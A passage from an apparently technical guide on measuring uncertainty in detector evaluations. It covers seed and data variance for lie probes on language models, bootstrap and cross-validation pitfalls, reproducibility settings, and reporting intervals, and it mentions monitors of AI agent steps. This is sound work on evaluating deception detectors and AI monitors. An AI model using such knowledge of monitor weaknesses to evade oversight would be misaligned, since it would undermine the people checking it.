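Goyal and colleagues separated the variation in their lie probes that came from the choice of data from the variation that came from the probe seed. They drew new training and test statements eight times and trained eight probes on each draw, each with a different seed. The probe seed changed only the starting weights and which connections were randomly switched off during training. They repeated these 64 runs for 1,120 combinations of language model, access to its internals, amount of data and probe size.

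In the median combination, the standard deviation of AUROC was 0.0081 across probe seeds and 0.0071 across data draws. Rerunning the training on one fixed dataset would therefore miss a large part of the variation. The figure for data draws mixes two effects, because each draw changed the test statements as well as the training statements. The least stable combination was a very small probe with 100 training transcripts, where the standard deviation across probe seeds was 0.131, too large to learn much about the recipe from a single run.

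Some recipes have no training seed to vary. Logistic regression has a single best solution for given data and settings, so Goyal and colleagues needed only eight fits per combination instead of 64. With 3,000 transcripts and access to one hidden layer, its mean AUROC was between 0.971 and 0.997 on the four language models, slightly above the best neural probe on each. Without access to hidden layers or word probabilities, the neural probe was slightly better. For a probe on hidden layers, a developer may therefore be able to remove the variation between seeds without lowering AUROC, though variation from the training data remains.

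A small change in AUROC can accompany a larger change in TPR at a strict threshold. If the scores in the running example are normally distributed, a change of 0.010 in AUROC moves the TPR at 1% FPR by about 4 percentage points. The evaluator should therefore measure directly how much that TPR varies between training runs. Each run needs a new threshold because retraining can change the scale of the scores.

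### Reruns that catch different examples

Two training runs can have the same TPR and still catch different positives. If each catches 80 of the 200 positives in the running example, they may share anywhere from none to all 80. If their catches were unrelated, they would share about 32. The standard deviation of the TPR doesn't measure this overlap.

*Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports large differences of this kind. A membership inference attack is a detector that predicts whether a given example was in a model's training data. Auditors use these attacks to check whether a model leaks private records, or whether it has "unlearned" a record that its owner wanted removed. Many of these attacks train shadow models, which imitate the target model, and use them to learn how a model responds to examples it was trained on.

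Wang and her colleagues compared three runs of one attack that used the same auxiliary data but different seeds. Their diagram shows that each run detected many members that the others missed, though the numbers of shared detections would make the comparison clearer.

The images came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and all three runs had an FPR of 0.1.

For a privacy audit, this matters more than a small change in AUROC, because someone checking whether a particular record is exposed could get a different answer from each run. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend combining several runs and several kinds of attack. On CIFAR-10, their combination had five times the TPR of the best single attack at an FPR of 0.1%. That gain comes from both mixing methods and rerunning them, so it doesn't show how much reruns alone would help.

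An evaluator can measure disagreement between training runs by recording the share of runs that catch each positive. Positives that every run misses suggest a weakness in the training recipe. Averaging several trained detectors might recover the positives that only some runs catch.

### Training several runs and combining the variances

To measure training variation, the evaluator needs several complete runs and one test set:

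1. Fix the recipe and choose $k$ training seeds before looking at any results.
2. Train one detector from each seed, repeating every random step that a new user of the recipe would repeat.
3. Score the same test set with all $k$ detectors and save every run's scores.
4. Compute the metric for each run, and report the mean, the standard deviation and $k$.

If readers want one interval for the recipe, the evaluator can add the variances. Write $s$ for the standard deviation across runs and SE for the standard error from the test examples. The standard error of the mean over $k$ runs is then

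$$\sqrt{\text{SE}^2+\frac{s^2}{k}}.$$

Averaging over $k$ training runs reduces only the training part of the variance, because all the runs share one test set and therefore much of its sampling error. With a test standard error of 0.0127 and a training standard deviation of 0.010, the total standard error is 0.016 for one run and 0.0135 for the mean of five. Around an AUROC of 0.93, the 95% interval is 0.898 to 0.962 for one run and 0.904 to 0.956 for the mean of five. The conditional interval, which leaves out training variation, is 0.905 to 0.955.

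| Training runs | Total standard error, 200 positives | Total standard error, 800 positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0162 | 0.0120 |
| 2 | 0.0145 | 0.0097 |
| 5 | 0.0135 | 0.0080 |
| 10 | 0.0131 | 0.0073 |
| Unlimited | 0.0127 | 0.0066 |

With 200 positives, there is little reason to train more than five times. With 800, training variation is the larger part of the error for a single run, and extra runs help more. (A single run provides no estimate of $s$, so its evaluator has to borrow one from similar detectors.)

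These totals are slightly too large because the spread between runs already includes some test noise. Two detectors with the same true AUROC will get different results on a finite test set if they misrank different examples. When their test errors have a correlation of 0.8, the correct total for five runs is 0.0122 instead of 0.0135. The evaluator can remove most of the excess by bootstrapping the mean. For each bootstrap replicate, the evaluator draws one set of test rows, computes all $k$ AUROCs on it, and stores their average. The standard deviation of these averages then replaces SE in the formula.

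Gulati and Wunder object to merging the two kinds of variation because they think the merged figure would describe neither their trained detector nor the recipe. They are right about the detector. For the recipe, however, the merged figure is the typical distance between the measured mean and the mean that unlimited runs and test examples would give. Reporting the two parts separately is still better, because readers can combine them but can't recover them from a published total.

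A company that retrains regularly may want a range for its next detector instead of for the average one. Predicting a single detector adds $s^2$ to the variance. After five runs with a mean of 0.93, the 95% range for the next detector's true AUROC is about 0.897 to 0.963.

Comparing two recipes requires the training variance of both. For the gap of 0.02, the paired test data contribute a standard error of 0.0080. With one run of each recipe, the interval for the gap between the recipes is −0.012 to 0.052. With five runs of each it is 0.000 to 0.040, and with ten it is 0.002 to 0.038. The original interval of 0.004 to 0.036 was correct for the two trained detectors, but using it to claim a difference between the recipes would have been premature.

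### Intervals from a handful of runs

A standard deviation estimated from only a few runs is uncertain. If the results are roughly normal, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the value observed over five runs, or 0.7 to 1.8 times the value observed over ten. With three runs, the range is 0.5 to 6.3 times, which is too wide to show that a recipe is stable, although three runs can still reveal that it is unstable.

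Bootstrapping the runs doesn't solve this. Suppose four seeds give AUROCs of 0.918, 0.926, 0.934 and 0.942. Drawing four values at a time with replacement and averaging them gives a percentile interval of 0.922 to 0.938. The $t$ interval for the same mean is

$$0.930\pm3.18\times\frac{0.0103}{\sqrt4},$$

or 0.914 to 0.946, which is twice as wide.

The bootstrap interval is too narrow for the same two reasons as a bootstrap over a few clusters. Its variance is too small by a factor of $(k-1)/k$, which reduces the width by 13% for four runs, and its multiplier is about 1.96 instead of the t interval's 3.18. The bootstrap interval is therefore $0.87\times1.96/3.18$, or 0.53, times as wide as the t interval, and would contain the recipe's mean only about 80% of the time. With 100 runs, as in the probe experiments on Gemini, the two methods agree closely.

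Both intervals describe the mean over training runs on this one test set. They don't include the variation from sampling test examples, and the conditional interval doesn't include the variation from retraining.

Counting runs as independent when they share data also makes an interval too narrow. Goyal and colleagues had 64 runs per combination but only eight draws of the data, and the eight runs on each draw share its peculiarities, so they averaged those runs and computed a $t$ interval from the eight averages. Treating all 64 runs as independent would have made the interval 2.1 times narrower in the median combination. Each draw is in effect a cluster, so running more probe seeds on each one can't make up for having too few draws.

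When a metric has a cap, averaging over runs can hide how well a single run performs. Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, compared detectors that rank a company's accounting entries so that an auditor can review the most suspicious ones. Their metric, fair-share type recall, credits each anomaly type only up to its share of the auditor's reviews. With 100 reviews and five common types, the cap is 20 per type.

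If one run finds 40 anomalies of one type and another finds 40 of a different type, each earns the full share for one of five types and scores 0.2. If someone averages the counts first, the average run appears to find 20 of each type, which earns two full shares and scores 0.4. Gronewald and colleagues point out this difference. They had kept only averages over seeds for their four private ledgers, so the reported scores on two of them are upper limits on the average score of a single run. Computing the metric for each run before averaging avoids the problem.

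### Reporting the best run

Some papers report only the best of several training runs. If the results are roughly normal, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.010, that adds 0.012 to the AUROC. The best of ten adds 1.54 standard deviations and the best of twenty adds 1.87. A researcher who reports the best of twenty seeds for a new method but runs the baseline only once could produce a gap of almost 0.02 between two equally good recipes.

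Part of that advantage can be real, because the best run may be a better detector. If test errors have a correlation of 0.8 between runs, about two-thirds of the extra 0.012 comes from the selected detector being better, and the other third is luck with the test set. The reported figure is then about 0.004 too high as an estimate for that detector and 0.012 too high as an estimate for the training recipe. A bootstrap interval around the best result does not correct either error.

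Goyal and colleagues used the best of 64 runs, chosen on the test set, for their contour plots of the trade-offs between access, data and computing power. They wanted to know what an auditor could achieve with given resources, which a single unlucky run would understate. But each draw of the data had its own test statements, so choosing the best run also favours easy test sets. In the median combination, the best run would be roughly 0.02 above the mean. Less stable combinations gain more, which can make small probes look closer to large ones than they are. The paper's tables and line plots give means over all 64 runs, so they are the safer basis for comparisons.

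A developer who plans to deploy the best run can choose it on separate validation data and then test it once. The conditional interval is then valid for that detector. The number of runs still belongs in the report, because anyone who trains only one detector with the same recipe should expect a lower result.

### Retraining inside each resample

New seeds show how results vary when the training data stay the same. To include variation from the training data, the evaluator can retrain the detector inside the bootstrap:

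1. Draw a resample of the training examples and a separate resample of the test examples. Draw whole clusters where examples share a source.
2. Run the entire recipe on the resampled training data with a new training seed.
3. Score the resampled test examples and store the AUROC.
4. Repeat, and take the standard deviation of the stored values.

The result reflects variation in the training data, training seeds and test examples together. Each retraining has to repeat every step that learns from data. Gulati and Wunder, for example, used the training set to select 32 attention heads, the small units inside a language model whose activations their probe reads. Different training data would lead to different heads, so a refit that kept the original 32 would miss part of the variation. They computed their published intervals with the heads and fitted networks held fixed, and they acknowledge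 that only resampling the full pipeline would give an unconditional interval.

How long retraining takes depends on the detector. Goyal and colleagues ran 71,680 lie-probe fits in 458 GPU-hours, or about 23 seconds per fit, including the search for good settings. At that rate, a thousand fits would take a little over six hours on one GPU. Retraining a fine-tuned language model a thousand times would take 2,000 hours if each run took two hours. Fifty refits are usually enough to estimate a standard deviation with a relative error of about 10%, but too few to estimate percentiles.

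A resample of the training data contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, with duplicates making up the rest of the resample. Detectors trained on it tend to be a little worse than the original, so the stored AUROCs are centred too low. It is therefore better to centre the confidence interval on the original estimate and set its width from their standard deviation than to use their percentiles as its endpoints.

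Copies cause another problem when a recipe holds back part of its training data to decide when to stop. If the split comes after the resampling, the same example can end up in both parts, and the detector can seem better than it is because it is scored on examples it trained on. Splitting the original examples first and then resampling within each part prevents this. The networks in *Auditing the Judge* have a similar problem, because the code repeats examples of the rarer class before splitting off the held-back part. Gulati and Wunder disclose this and note that the final test set is unaffected.

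### The problem with cross-validated AUROC

Researchers with little data often use cross-validation instead of a separate test set. Cross-validation measures how well the training procedure works on slightly less data than is available, because with ten parts, or folds, each detector trains on only 90% of the data. Developers usually then train a final detector on all the data and deploy it, which leaves no unused examples to test it on.

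Pooling the scores from all the folds into one AUROC can be misleading, because the detectors may use different scales. Suppose one detector scores its positive 0.9 and its negative 0.7, and another scores its positive 0.6 and its negative 0.2. Each ranks its own pair correctly, so each has an AUROC of 1. In the pooled data, the positive at 0.6 falls below the negative at 0.7, so the AUROC drops to 0.75.

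In the extreme case, pooling scores across retrained detectors can give an uninformative detector an AUROC of 0 instead of 0.5. For example, suppose a detector ignores its input and outputs the share of positives in its training data. In leave-one-out cross-validation on 10 positives and 10 negatives, it outputs 9/19 when the held-out example is positive and 10/19 when it is negative, so every positive scores below every negative.

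Computing the AUROC within each fold and averaging the results avoids both errors, provided each fold contains examples of both classes. With very few positives, the evaluator can instead leave out one positive and one negative together, train on the rest, and check whether the positive scores higher. The share of pairs in which it does is an estimate of the AUROC. This takes one training run per pair, which means 100 runs for 10 positives and 10 negatives, but 200,000 for the running example.

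A confidence interval is harder to compute than the estimate because the results from the folds are not independent. Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no formula gives an unbiased estimate of the variance of a single cross-validation for every kind of data. Bootstrapping the pooled scores ignores the dependence between folds. Repeating the whole cross-validation inside each resample accounts for variation in the data but takes ten times as much computation as an ordinary refit. All copies of an example must also stay in the same fold.

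Repeated random splits have the same weakness. The eight data draws in the lie-detection study all divide the same 482 statements into 337 for training and 145 for testing, so any two test sets share about 30% of their statements. The $t$ interval shows how the mean AUROC changes when someone redraws the split, but it is probably too narrow for a claim about new statements. A rough correction by Nadeau and Bengio replaces the factor 1/8 in the variance of the mean with 1/8 + 145/337. In the median combination, this widens the interval from about ±0.006 to about ±0.0125.

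## Making a reported number reproducible, and why unseeded training prevents it

Suppose a paper reports an AUROC of 0.930 for a probe, and another researcher wants to reproduce it. If the original team saved the test scores, she can recompute the AUROC from them in under a second. If she has only the code and the data, she has to train a new probe, whose AUROC might be 0.921 or 0.934 even if nobody made a mistake.

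### Three standards for a repeated result

Under the strictest standard, bitwise reproducibility, running the computation again must give exactly the same stored numbers. A looser standard requires the same value within a tolerance chosen in advance, such as 0.001 for AUROC. The loosest requires only the same conclusion, for example that the probe beats a keyword filter.

The first standard also depends on the machine. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) calls a computation "deterministic" if it gives the same bits every time on one machine with one set of software, and "reproducible" if it also gives those bits on other kinds of hardware. A training run can easily be deterministic without being reproducible in this sense.

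A detector's result comes from three stages, and each needs different things from the first team:

| Stage | Needed for the same bits | Needed for the same value within a tolerance | Needed for the same conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the detector | All seeds, deterministic settings, the same software and hardware | No guarantee for a neural network without the same bits | Several new seeds that all support the claim |
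| Scoring the test set | Saved weights, the same machine, number format and batches | Saved weights and any suitable machine | Saved or retrained weights |
| Resampling the scores | Saved scores, the seed, the code and the library version | Saved scores and enough resamples | Saved scores |

Resampling easily meets the strictest standard because it involves almost no rounding. The `auroc` function given earlier counts wins and ties, which are whole numbers, and divides once at the end. Sorting the stored values and picking the 250th takes no arithmetic. Training a neural network, by contrast, takes billions of rounded additions, and each step starts from the previous step's rounded result.

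### What an unseeded run loses

When a training script sets no seed, the library usually gets an unpredictable one from the operating system. That seed determines the starting weights, the order of the training examples and which parts of the network dropout randomly switches off during training. The script doesn't save the seed, so it is lost when the program ends.

Nobody can recover the seed by guessing. Each lie probe that Goyal and colleagues trained took 23 seconds to fit. If the library picked the seed from $2^{53}$ possible values, trying them all at that speed would take one GPU about 6.6 billion years. Even then, the published AUROC wouldn't identify the right seed, because many seeds give the same rounded value.

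Adding a seed to the training script later makes future runs repeatable, but the next run still produces a different detector, with different weights and errors. If the old detector is already in use, the AUROC from the new run does not measure its performance.

Scripts can also be partly seeded. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), the official guidance for a widely used neural network library, lists separate seeds for PyTorch, Python and NumPy. NumPy's newer generator objects are not affected by the global NumPy seed, and the processes that load data in parallel need seeding too. A script that seeds PyTorch but shuffles with an unseeded NumPy generator reproduces the starting weights but not the data order. Seeds derived from Python's built-in hash of a text string can also vary, because by default that hash changes from one process to the next. Donaghy and colleagues used a fixed hash function,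 SHA-256, to derive the seeds that shuffle their training data.

Giving each random step its own seed helps. Jahn and Siebert (2022), in *Engineering the Neural Automatic Passenger Counter*, used one seed for the starting weights and another for data order and dropout, so they could vary either one while holding the other fixed.

Reproducing a trained model requires recording more than its seeds. In *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, Hatta (2026) says that code, data, settings, the random numbers drawn, software and hardware jointly determine a trained model. The random numbers drawn depend on both the seed and how the computer divides work between processes. Donaghy and colleagues point out that, with ordinary data loaders, changing the number of parallel workers changes the order of the training batches.

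### Logistic regression and small neural probes

A missing seed matters less when training has only one possible end point. Logistic regression minimizes a convex loss, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. With an L2 penalty, which increases with the size of the weights, the loss has exactly one minimum. A solver that runs to convergence reaches it from any starting weights, so two runs agree to several decimals, though usually not to the last bit.

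Both conditions matter for probes. A hidden layer in an eight-billion-parameter language model typically produces about 4,000 numbers per token. With only a few hundred training examples, some weighted sum of those numbers will almost certainly separate the classes perfectly. Without a penalty, the loss then keeps falling as the weights grow, and the result depends on when the solver stops. The random split into training and test data also needs a seed, whatever the model.

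A reader therefore can't tell from the name "logistic regression" whether a probe's result depends on the seed. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained logistic probes on small random batches and stopped when the validation loss no longer improved. Such a probe may stop short of the training loss's minimum, at a point that varies with the seed.

Training a neural probe with even one hidden layer can end at many different sets of weights, so repeating a result exactly requires the seed. With the seed, exact repetition can be quite easy. Khatri retrained 864 logistic and neural probes from the same stored activations with the same seed, and the accuracy matched exactly in all 7,776 evaluations. But equal accuracies don't prove that the weights are equal. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) describes a stricter check, which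 compares hashes of the trained weights. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that almost certainly changes if any bit does.

### Why the same seed can give different weights

In the earlier rounding example, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 added up to 0.6000000000000001 in one order and 0.6 in the other. The difference starts with the first sum, because 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, while 0.2 + 0.3 gives exactly 0.5.

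Suppose a positive and a negative both get their scores by adding these three numbers. If the computer adds them in the same order for both, the scores tie, which counts as half a win. If it uses the first order for the positive and the second for the negative, the positive scores higher, which counts as a full win. With 200 positives and 1,000 negatives, that changes the AUROC by 0.0000025. This is too small to notice in a finished detector, but during training the difference between the sums feeds into every later step.

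A GPU adds long lists of numbers on many cores at once. In an atomic add, each core adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition depends on timing, which no seed controls. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a language model's forward pass, which computes its output, typically contains no atomic adds. The backward pass, which computes how to change the weights, often does. Fine-tuning a language model as a detector therefore carries more of this risk than training a probe on stored activations.

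Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, measured the effect on an image classifier. They trained it 50 times with the same seeds and 50 times with different ones, after checking that the fixed seeds did fix the starting weights and the data order. The standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.020 with the same seeds and 0.027 with different ones, a ratio of 0.74. (These values look too large beside those for the loss, 0.0030 and 0.0035, so the two columns may be swapped. The ratio for the loss was 0.87.)

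Jahn and Siebert quote the 74% as a share of the variance, but it is a ratio of standard deviations. The ratio of variances is $0.74^2$, or 55%. With 50 runs in each group, the 95% interval for the ratio of standard deviations is roughly 0.56 to 0.98 if the results are normally distributed.

A larger experiment suggests that it makes little sense to assign each source of randomness a share of the variation. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a small image classifier 100 times for each source, holding the others fixed. One source was cuDNN, a GPU library whose operations can run in a deterministic mode or a faster nondeterministic one.

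| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy | Test images on which two runs disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 points | 10.7% |
| Order of training examples | 0.25 points | 10.6% |
| Random alterations to the images | 0.23 points | 10.7% |
| cuDNN's nondeterministic operations | 0.22 points | 10.5% |
| All four | 0.26 points | 10.7% |

The four sources together give an observed standard deviation of 0.26 points, compared with about 0.47 if they contributed independently. Because 0.26 is barely more than any one source gives alone, a researcher who fixes every seed but leaves cuDNN in its faster mode gets almost as much variation as one who fixes nothing.

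Summers and Dinneen traced this to the instability of training. They trained the network twice with identical settings, changing only one starting weight, by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows. The two accuracies differed by 0.18 points after one pass through the training data, 2.3 after two and 10.4 after three. The final accuracies were close, at 90.0% and 90.1%, but the final weights were different. Across repeats with other one-bit changes, the final models varied roughly as much as with any other source of randomness. With linear models, however, the whole course of training stayed close to the original after a one-bit change.

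A detector's TPR is its accuracy on a single class, which can vary more between training runs than overall accuracy does. *Silent Failures Beyond the 32-Bit Index Range* (2026) cites 2020 work by Pham and colleagues, who found that identical training runs differed by up to 2.9% in overall accuracy and up to 52.4% in accuracy on a single class. These are the largest differences they found, so typical ones are smaller.

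### Deterministic settings and their cost

Researchers can now remove most of this variation on a single machine. For PyTorch, the main settings are:

```python
import random
import numpy as np
import torch

seed = 1
random.seed(seed)
np.random.seed(seed)
torch.manual_seed(seed)
torch.backends.cudnn.benchmark = False
torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)
```

The line with `benchmark` stops cuDNN from timing several algorithms and keeping the fastest, which can differ between runs. The last line makes PyTorch use deterministic operations where they exist and raise an error where it has none. Khatri also used a fixed working-memory configuration for cuBLAS, the GPU library for matrix multiplication.

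Turning the error into a warning with `warn_only=True` can defeat its purpose, because the fast attention routines then print one warning and continue with their nondeterministic backward pass. *PyDPF* (2025), which presents a package for tracking hidden states over time, warns that several of the package's methods use a running-sum operation that may stay nondeterministic even with the deterministic setting on.

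PyTorch's developers do not guarantee identical results across releases or platforms, or between a CPU and a GPU. One reason is that some processors compute $a\times b+c$ in one instruction and round once, while others multiply, round, add and round again. Random draws can differ too. Donaghy and colleagues explain that a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU produce three different sequences from the same seed.

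Donaghy and colleagues removed these differences with their own library of operations, which fixes the order of every sum and calculates each random number from the seed and the number's position. They used it to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. Anyone can rerun a single training step on an ordinary computer and check that every bit matches. Few detector developers need bitwise reproducibility across hardware, but this work shows that it is possible for a fairly large model.

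Deterministic settings usually slow training down:

| Setting | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Deterministic cuDNN operations | About 15% in speed |
| PyTorch's deterministic algorithms | 20–30% more training time |
| Replacing the one nondeterministic operation in a network | About 1% more training time |
| Deterministic FlashAttention-3, a fast attention routine | Up to 37.9% lower throughput |
| Fixing the instruction set in oneMKL, Intel's mathematics library | Can more than halve the speed |

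The first figure is from Summers and Dinneen, the next two are from *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization*, and the last two are from *DASH* (2026) and *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026). The figures come from different models and machines, so they can't be used to rank the settings.

If deterministic settings add 30% to training time, a probe that trains in 23 seconds takes about seven seconds longer, so there is little reason not to use them. A two-hour fine-tuning run could take up to 3.2 hours if all of it slowed down as much as FlashAttention-3 can, which may still be worthwhile for an audit or for finding a bug. Deterministic settings make a single run repeatable, but results can still vary as much as before from one seed to the next.

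### Scores that change with the batch

Even with fixed weights, a detector that uses a language model may not give the same scores twice. Servers process several requests together in a batch. Each GPU core can add up the numbers for its own requests when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum across several cores and combines the parts. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding.

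Thinking Machines Lab describes how a server can give the same bits whenever it receives exactly the same batch, yet give a user different results for the same request. The user controls only one request in the batch, and other users' requests determine the batch's size. A seed can't prevent this variation because the server isn't drawing random numbers when it occurs. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) likewise distinguishes seeds, which control the sampling of words, from repeatable arithmetic, which requires deterministic operations and results that don't depend on the batch.

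Khatri measured the effect on probes that classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not. The experiment ran three language models of four to eight billion parameters on these texts in batches of 4, 8 and 16, with PyTorch's deterministic algorithms on. Khatri then compared each probe's classifications of the same examples between runs. The table shows the results when only the batch size changed.

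| Number format | Verdicts that changed, probe on the prompt | Verdicts that changed, probe on the 20th generated token | Examples where the 20th token differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| float16 | 0.018% | 0.63% | 3.6% |
| bfloat16 | 0.14% | 3.6% | 25% |

Both 16-bit formats keep fewer digits than the 32-bit format, and bfloat16 keeps the fewest. On a test set of 1,200 examples, the bfloat16 rates mean about two changed verdicts for a probe that reads the prompt and 44 for one that reads the 20th generated token.

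The difference between two and 44 comes mostly from changes in the generated text. A rounding difference can change which word the model gives the highest probability, and the rest of the reply then differs too. Across all the changes of batch size and number format, 12.9% of verdicts on the 20th token changed when the generated words differed, compared with 0.15% when they matched.

Khatri reports that the overall metrics barely changed, by at most 0.0005 in AUROC and 0.34 percentage points in TPR at 1% FPR. In the running example the standard errors are 0.0127 and 5.7 percentage points, so changes this small would not affect an interval much. The AUROC figures appear to be averages in which gains and losses cancel, so single runs may have differed more. The tasks were also easy, and Khatri expects safety probes at low FPRs to be more sensitive.

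A matching AUROC is weak evidence that two scoring runs agree, because gains on some examples can cancel losses on others. At the 20th token, 2.8% of verdicts changed, but accuracy changed by only 0.31 points on average. Comparing the scores example by example is a better way to check a rerun against a tolerance.

Language models used as judges have the same problem. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that their users often assume the output is repeatable when the model always picks its most likely word. The risk grows if the judge reasons before scoring. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that tiny differences early in a reasoning model's output can change its chain of thought and affect accuracy. Reading the score from the model's word probabilities avoids some large jumps, but *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026)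 points out that these probabilities can also vary between runs.

When scores are coarse, a small change in them can cause a large change in the reported TPR. The monitor that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested gave the top score of 100 to about 1.1% of the negative steps, so its TPR at 1% FPR was zero. If a different batch size had lowered slightly more than a tenth of those steps to 99, a threshold of 100 would have kept the FPR within 1%, and the TPR would have risen to about 60%.

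An evaluator who runs the model can prevent most of this:

- Keep the batch size, the order of the examples and the padding (the filler that makes all inputs in a batch equally long) the same. With 1,200 examples and a batch size of 32, the last batch has only 16, so adding or removing examples can change the arithmetic for some of the others.
- Use 32-bit numbers if memory allows. No verdict changed in any of Khatri's 201,960 comparisons with this format, although that result covers only two types of GPU.
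- Use batch-invariant operations, which add in the same order at any batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for serving language models, adopted them.
- Save the generated text and have the probe read it as a fixed input, instead of generating it again.

When evaluators use a commercial model through an API, they usually control only the last of these. The saved outputs are then the only way to recover the exact result.

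### What to save and what to rerun

The steps below start with what is easiest to lose. They also apply to a detector already trained without a seed, if its weights still exist.

1. **Save the trained weights.** Include everything the detector needs to produce a score: the exact version of the language model, the layer and token position, the threshold, and the means and standard deviations used to rescale the activations. A logistic probe on 4,096 activations takes about 16 kilobytes, and one with a hidden layer of 256 units takes about four megabytes.
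2. **Save one row per test example.** Each row needs a permanent identifier, the label, the cluster and the score, and a separate list should show which examples were in the training, validation and test sets. Keep the scores at full precision, which takes 9 significant digits for 32-bit numbers and 17 for 64-bit ones. Rounding 0.99991 and 0.99996 to three decimals creates a tie that wasn't there.
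3. **Fix the resampling seed.** Record it with the number of resamples, the code and the library versions. Anyone with the saved scores can now recompute the interval exactly.
4. **Retrain from several recorded seeds.** Follow the steps in the previous section with the original data split, and save every run's weights as well as its scores.
5. **Compare the published number with the new runs**, and say whether it lies within their spread.

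Suppose the unseeded probe had a published AUROC of 0.930, and five seeded reruns give 0.915, 0.918, 0.921, 0.924 and 0.927. The published value is higher than all five, but this is weak evidence of a problem, because a run that differed only in its seed would be the highest of the six one time in six. It would also be the lowest one time in six, so requiring the published value to fall within the range of the five reruns would reject an ordinary result a third of the time.

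A prediction interval is a better test. For $k$ reruns with mean $\bar A$ and standard deviation $s$, another run of the same recipe should fall within

$$\bar A\pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\frac1k}$$

about 95% of the time if the results are roughly normal, where $t$ comes from the $t$ distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. Here the mean is 0.921, $s$ is 0.0047 and $t$ is 2.78, so the range is 0.907 to 0.935. The published 0.930 is compatible with the recipe, but 0.921 is the better estimate of what someone else will get. (The range leaves out sampling error in the test set because all six detectors use the same examples.)

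If the published number had been 0.950, the seed probably wouldn't explain the difference. The code, data or settings may have changed since the original run, or the first team may have reported the best of many runs. Saved weights help show which explanation is right. If they still score 0.950 on the archived test set, the number was correct for that detector, and it remains to find out why the same training recipe no longer produces a similar score. If the weights are gone, no one can check the published number, and the seeded reruns should replace it.

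## Reporting an interval and checking one that someone else reported

Most readers of a paper have neither the detector's weights nor its saved scores, so they have to judge an interval from the text and tables. For the running example, two sentences give them what they need:

> On 200 positives and 1,000 negatives, one trained detector had an AUROC of 0.930 (95% percentile bootstrap interval 0.905 to 0.955). The interval comes from 9,999 resamples of single examples, stratified by class, using NumPy `default_rng` with seed 1. It does not account for variation between training runs, label errors, or attacks from sources outside the test set.

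In a table, each metric gets one row:

| Metric | Estimate (95% interval) | Positives, negatives | Resampled unit | Interval, B, seed | Training runs | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.930 (0.905 to 0.955) | 200, 1,000 | Single examples, by class | Percentile, 9,999, seed 1 | 1 | Retraining, label errors, new sources |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 40.5% (29% to 52%) | 200, 1,000 | Single examples, by class; new threshold each time | Percentile, 9,999, seed 1 | 1 | Retraining, label errors, new sources |

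The number of examples in each class matters more than the total. Anglin is particularly concerned about papers that omit the relevant sample size, which for a TPR is the number of positives. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), which covers how to test language models that screen scientific literature, recommends publishing the full confusion matrix (the counts of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections). With those four numbers, a reader can compute Wilson intervals for the TPR and FPR even if the paper gives none.

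Label errors belong in the last column because many evaluators now use a language model to label examples as positive or negative. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found that significance tests on such a judge's raw scores produce too many false positives. For many measures of agreement, the risk of a false positive was highest when the judge agreed almost perfectly with human raters.

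*PaperCritic* (2026), which presents a language model that reviews the soundness of research papers, comes close to the model sentence. Its appendix gives 95% percentile intervals from 100,000 resamples of 100 test papers, with seed 42 and the same draws for every model. According to the appendix, the results come from single runs and the point estimates come from the original test set, which rules out the mistake of publishing the resamples' average.

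### How often papers give an interval

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. That figure is a little uncertain, because when two reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 over all the questions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

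Arawjo also gives 16% for "over 400" benchmark papers, but this appears to be the same count. In psychology, Anglin searched informally for articles that used large language models and reported precision and recall or F1. Fewer than half gave a standard error or a confidence interval for these metrics, though she does not give the number of articles.

Neither survey was specific to detectors, and the conference review stops at 2024, so current practice could be better. Authors now have more encouragement to report intervals. According to Arawjo, proposed guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Canadian AI Safety Institute call for them, but two popular evaluation tools, Weave and promptfoo, still don't compute them. The checklist for authors reproduced in *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) includes questions about which source of variation an error bar covers,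 how it was calculated, and whether it is a standard deviation or a standard error. With five training runs, the standard deviation is 2.2 times the standard error of the mean.

### Checks that need only the published table

Dividing the width of a 95% interval by 3.92 gives the standard error it implies, which is the first thing to check. For the running example this is 0.050/3.92, or 0.0128, and the Hanley–McNeil formula gives 0.0127 from the AUROC and the class counts. The formula assumes a shape for the scores, so a ratio between 0.7 and 1.3 of the implied standard error to the formula's is unremarkable. For a TPR or FPR at a fixed threshold, the comparison is with $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which makes no such assumption, so a difference of more than a few percent needs an explanation.

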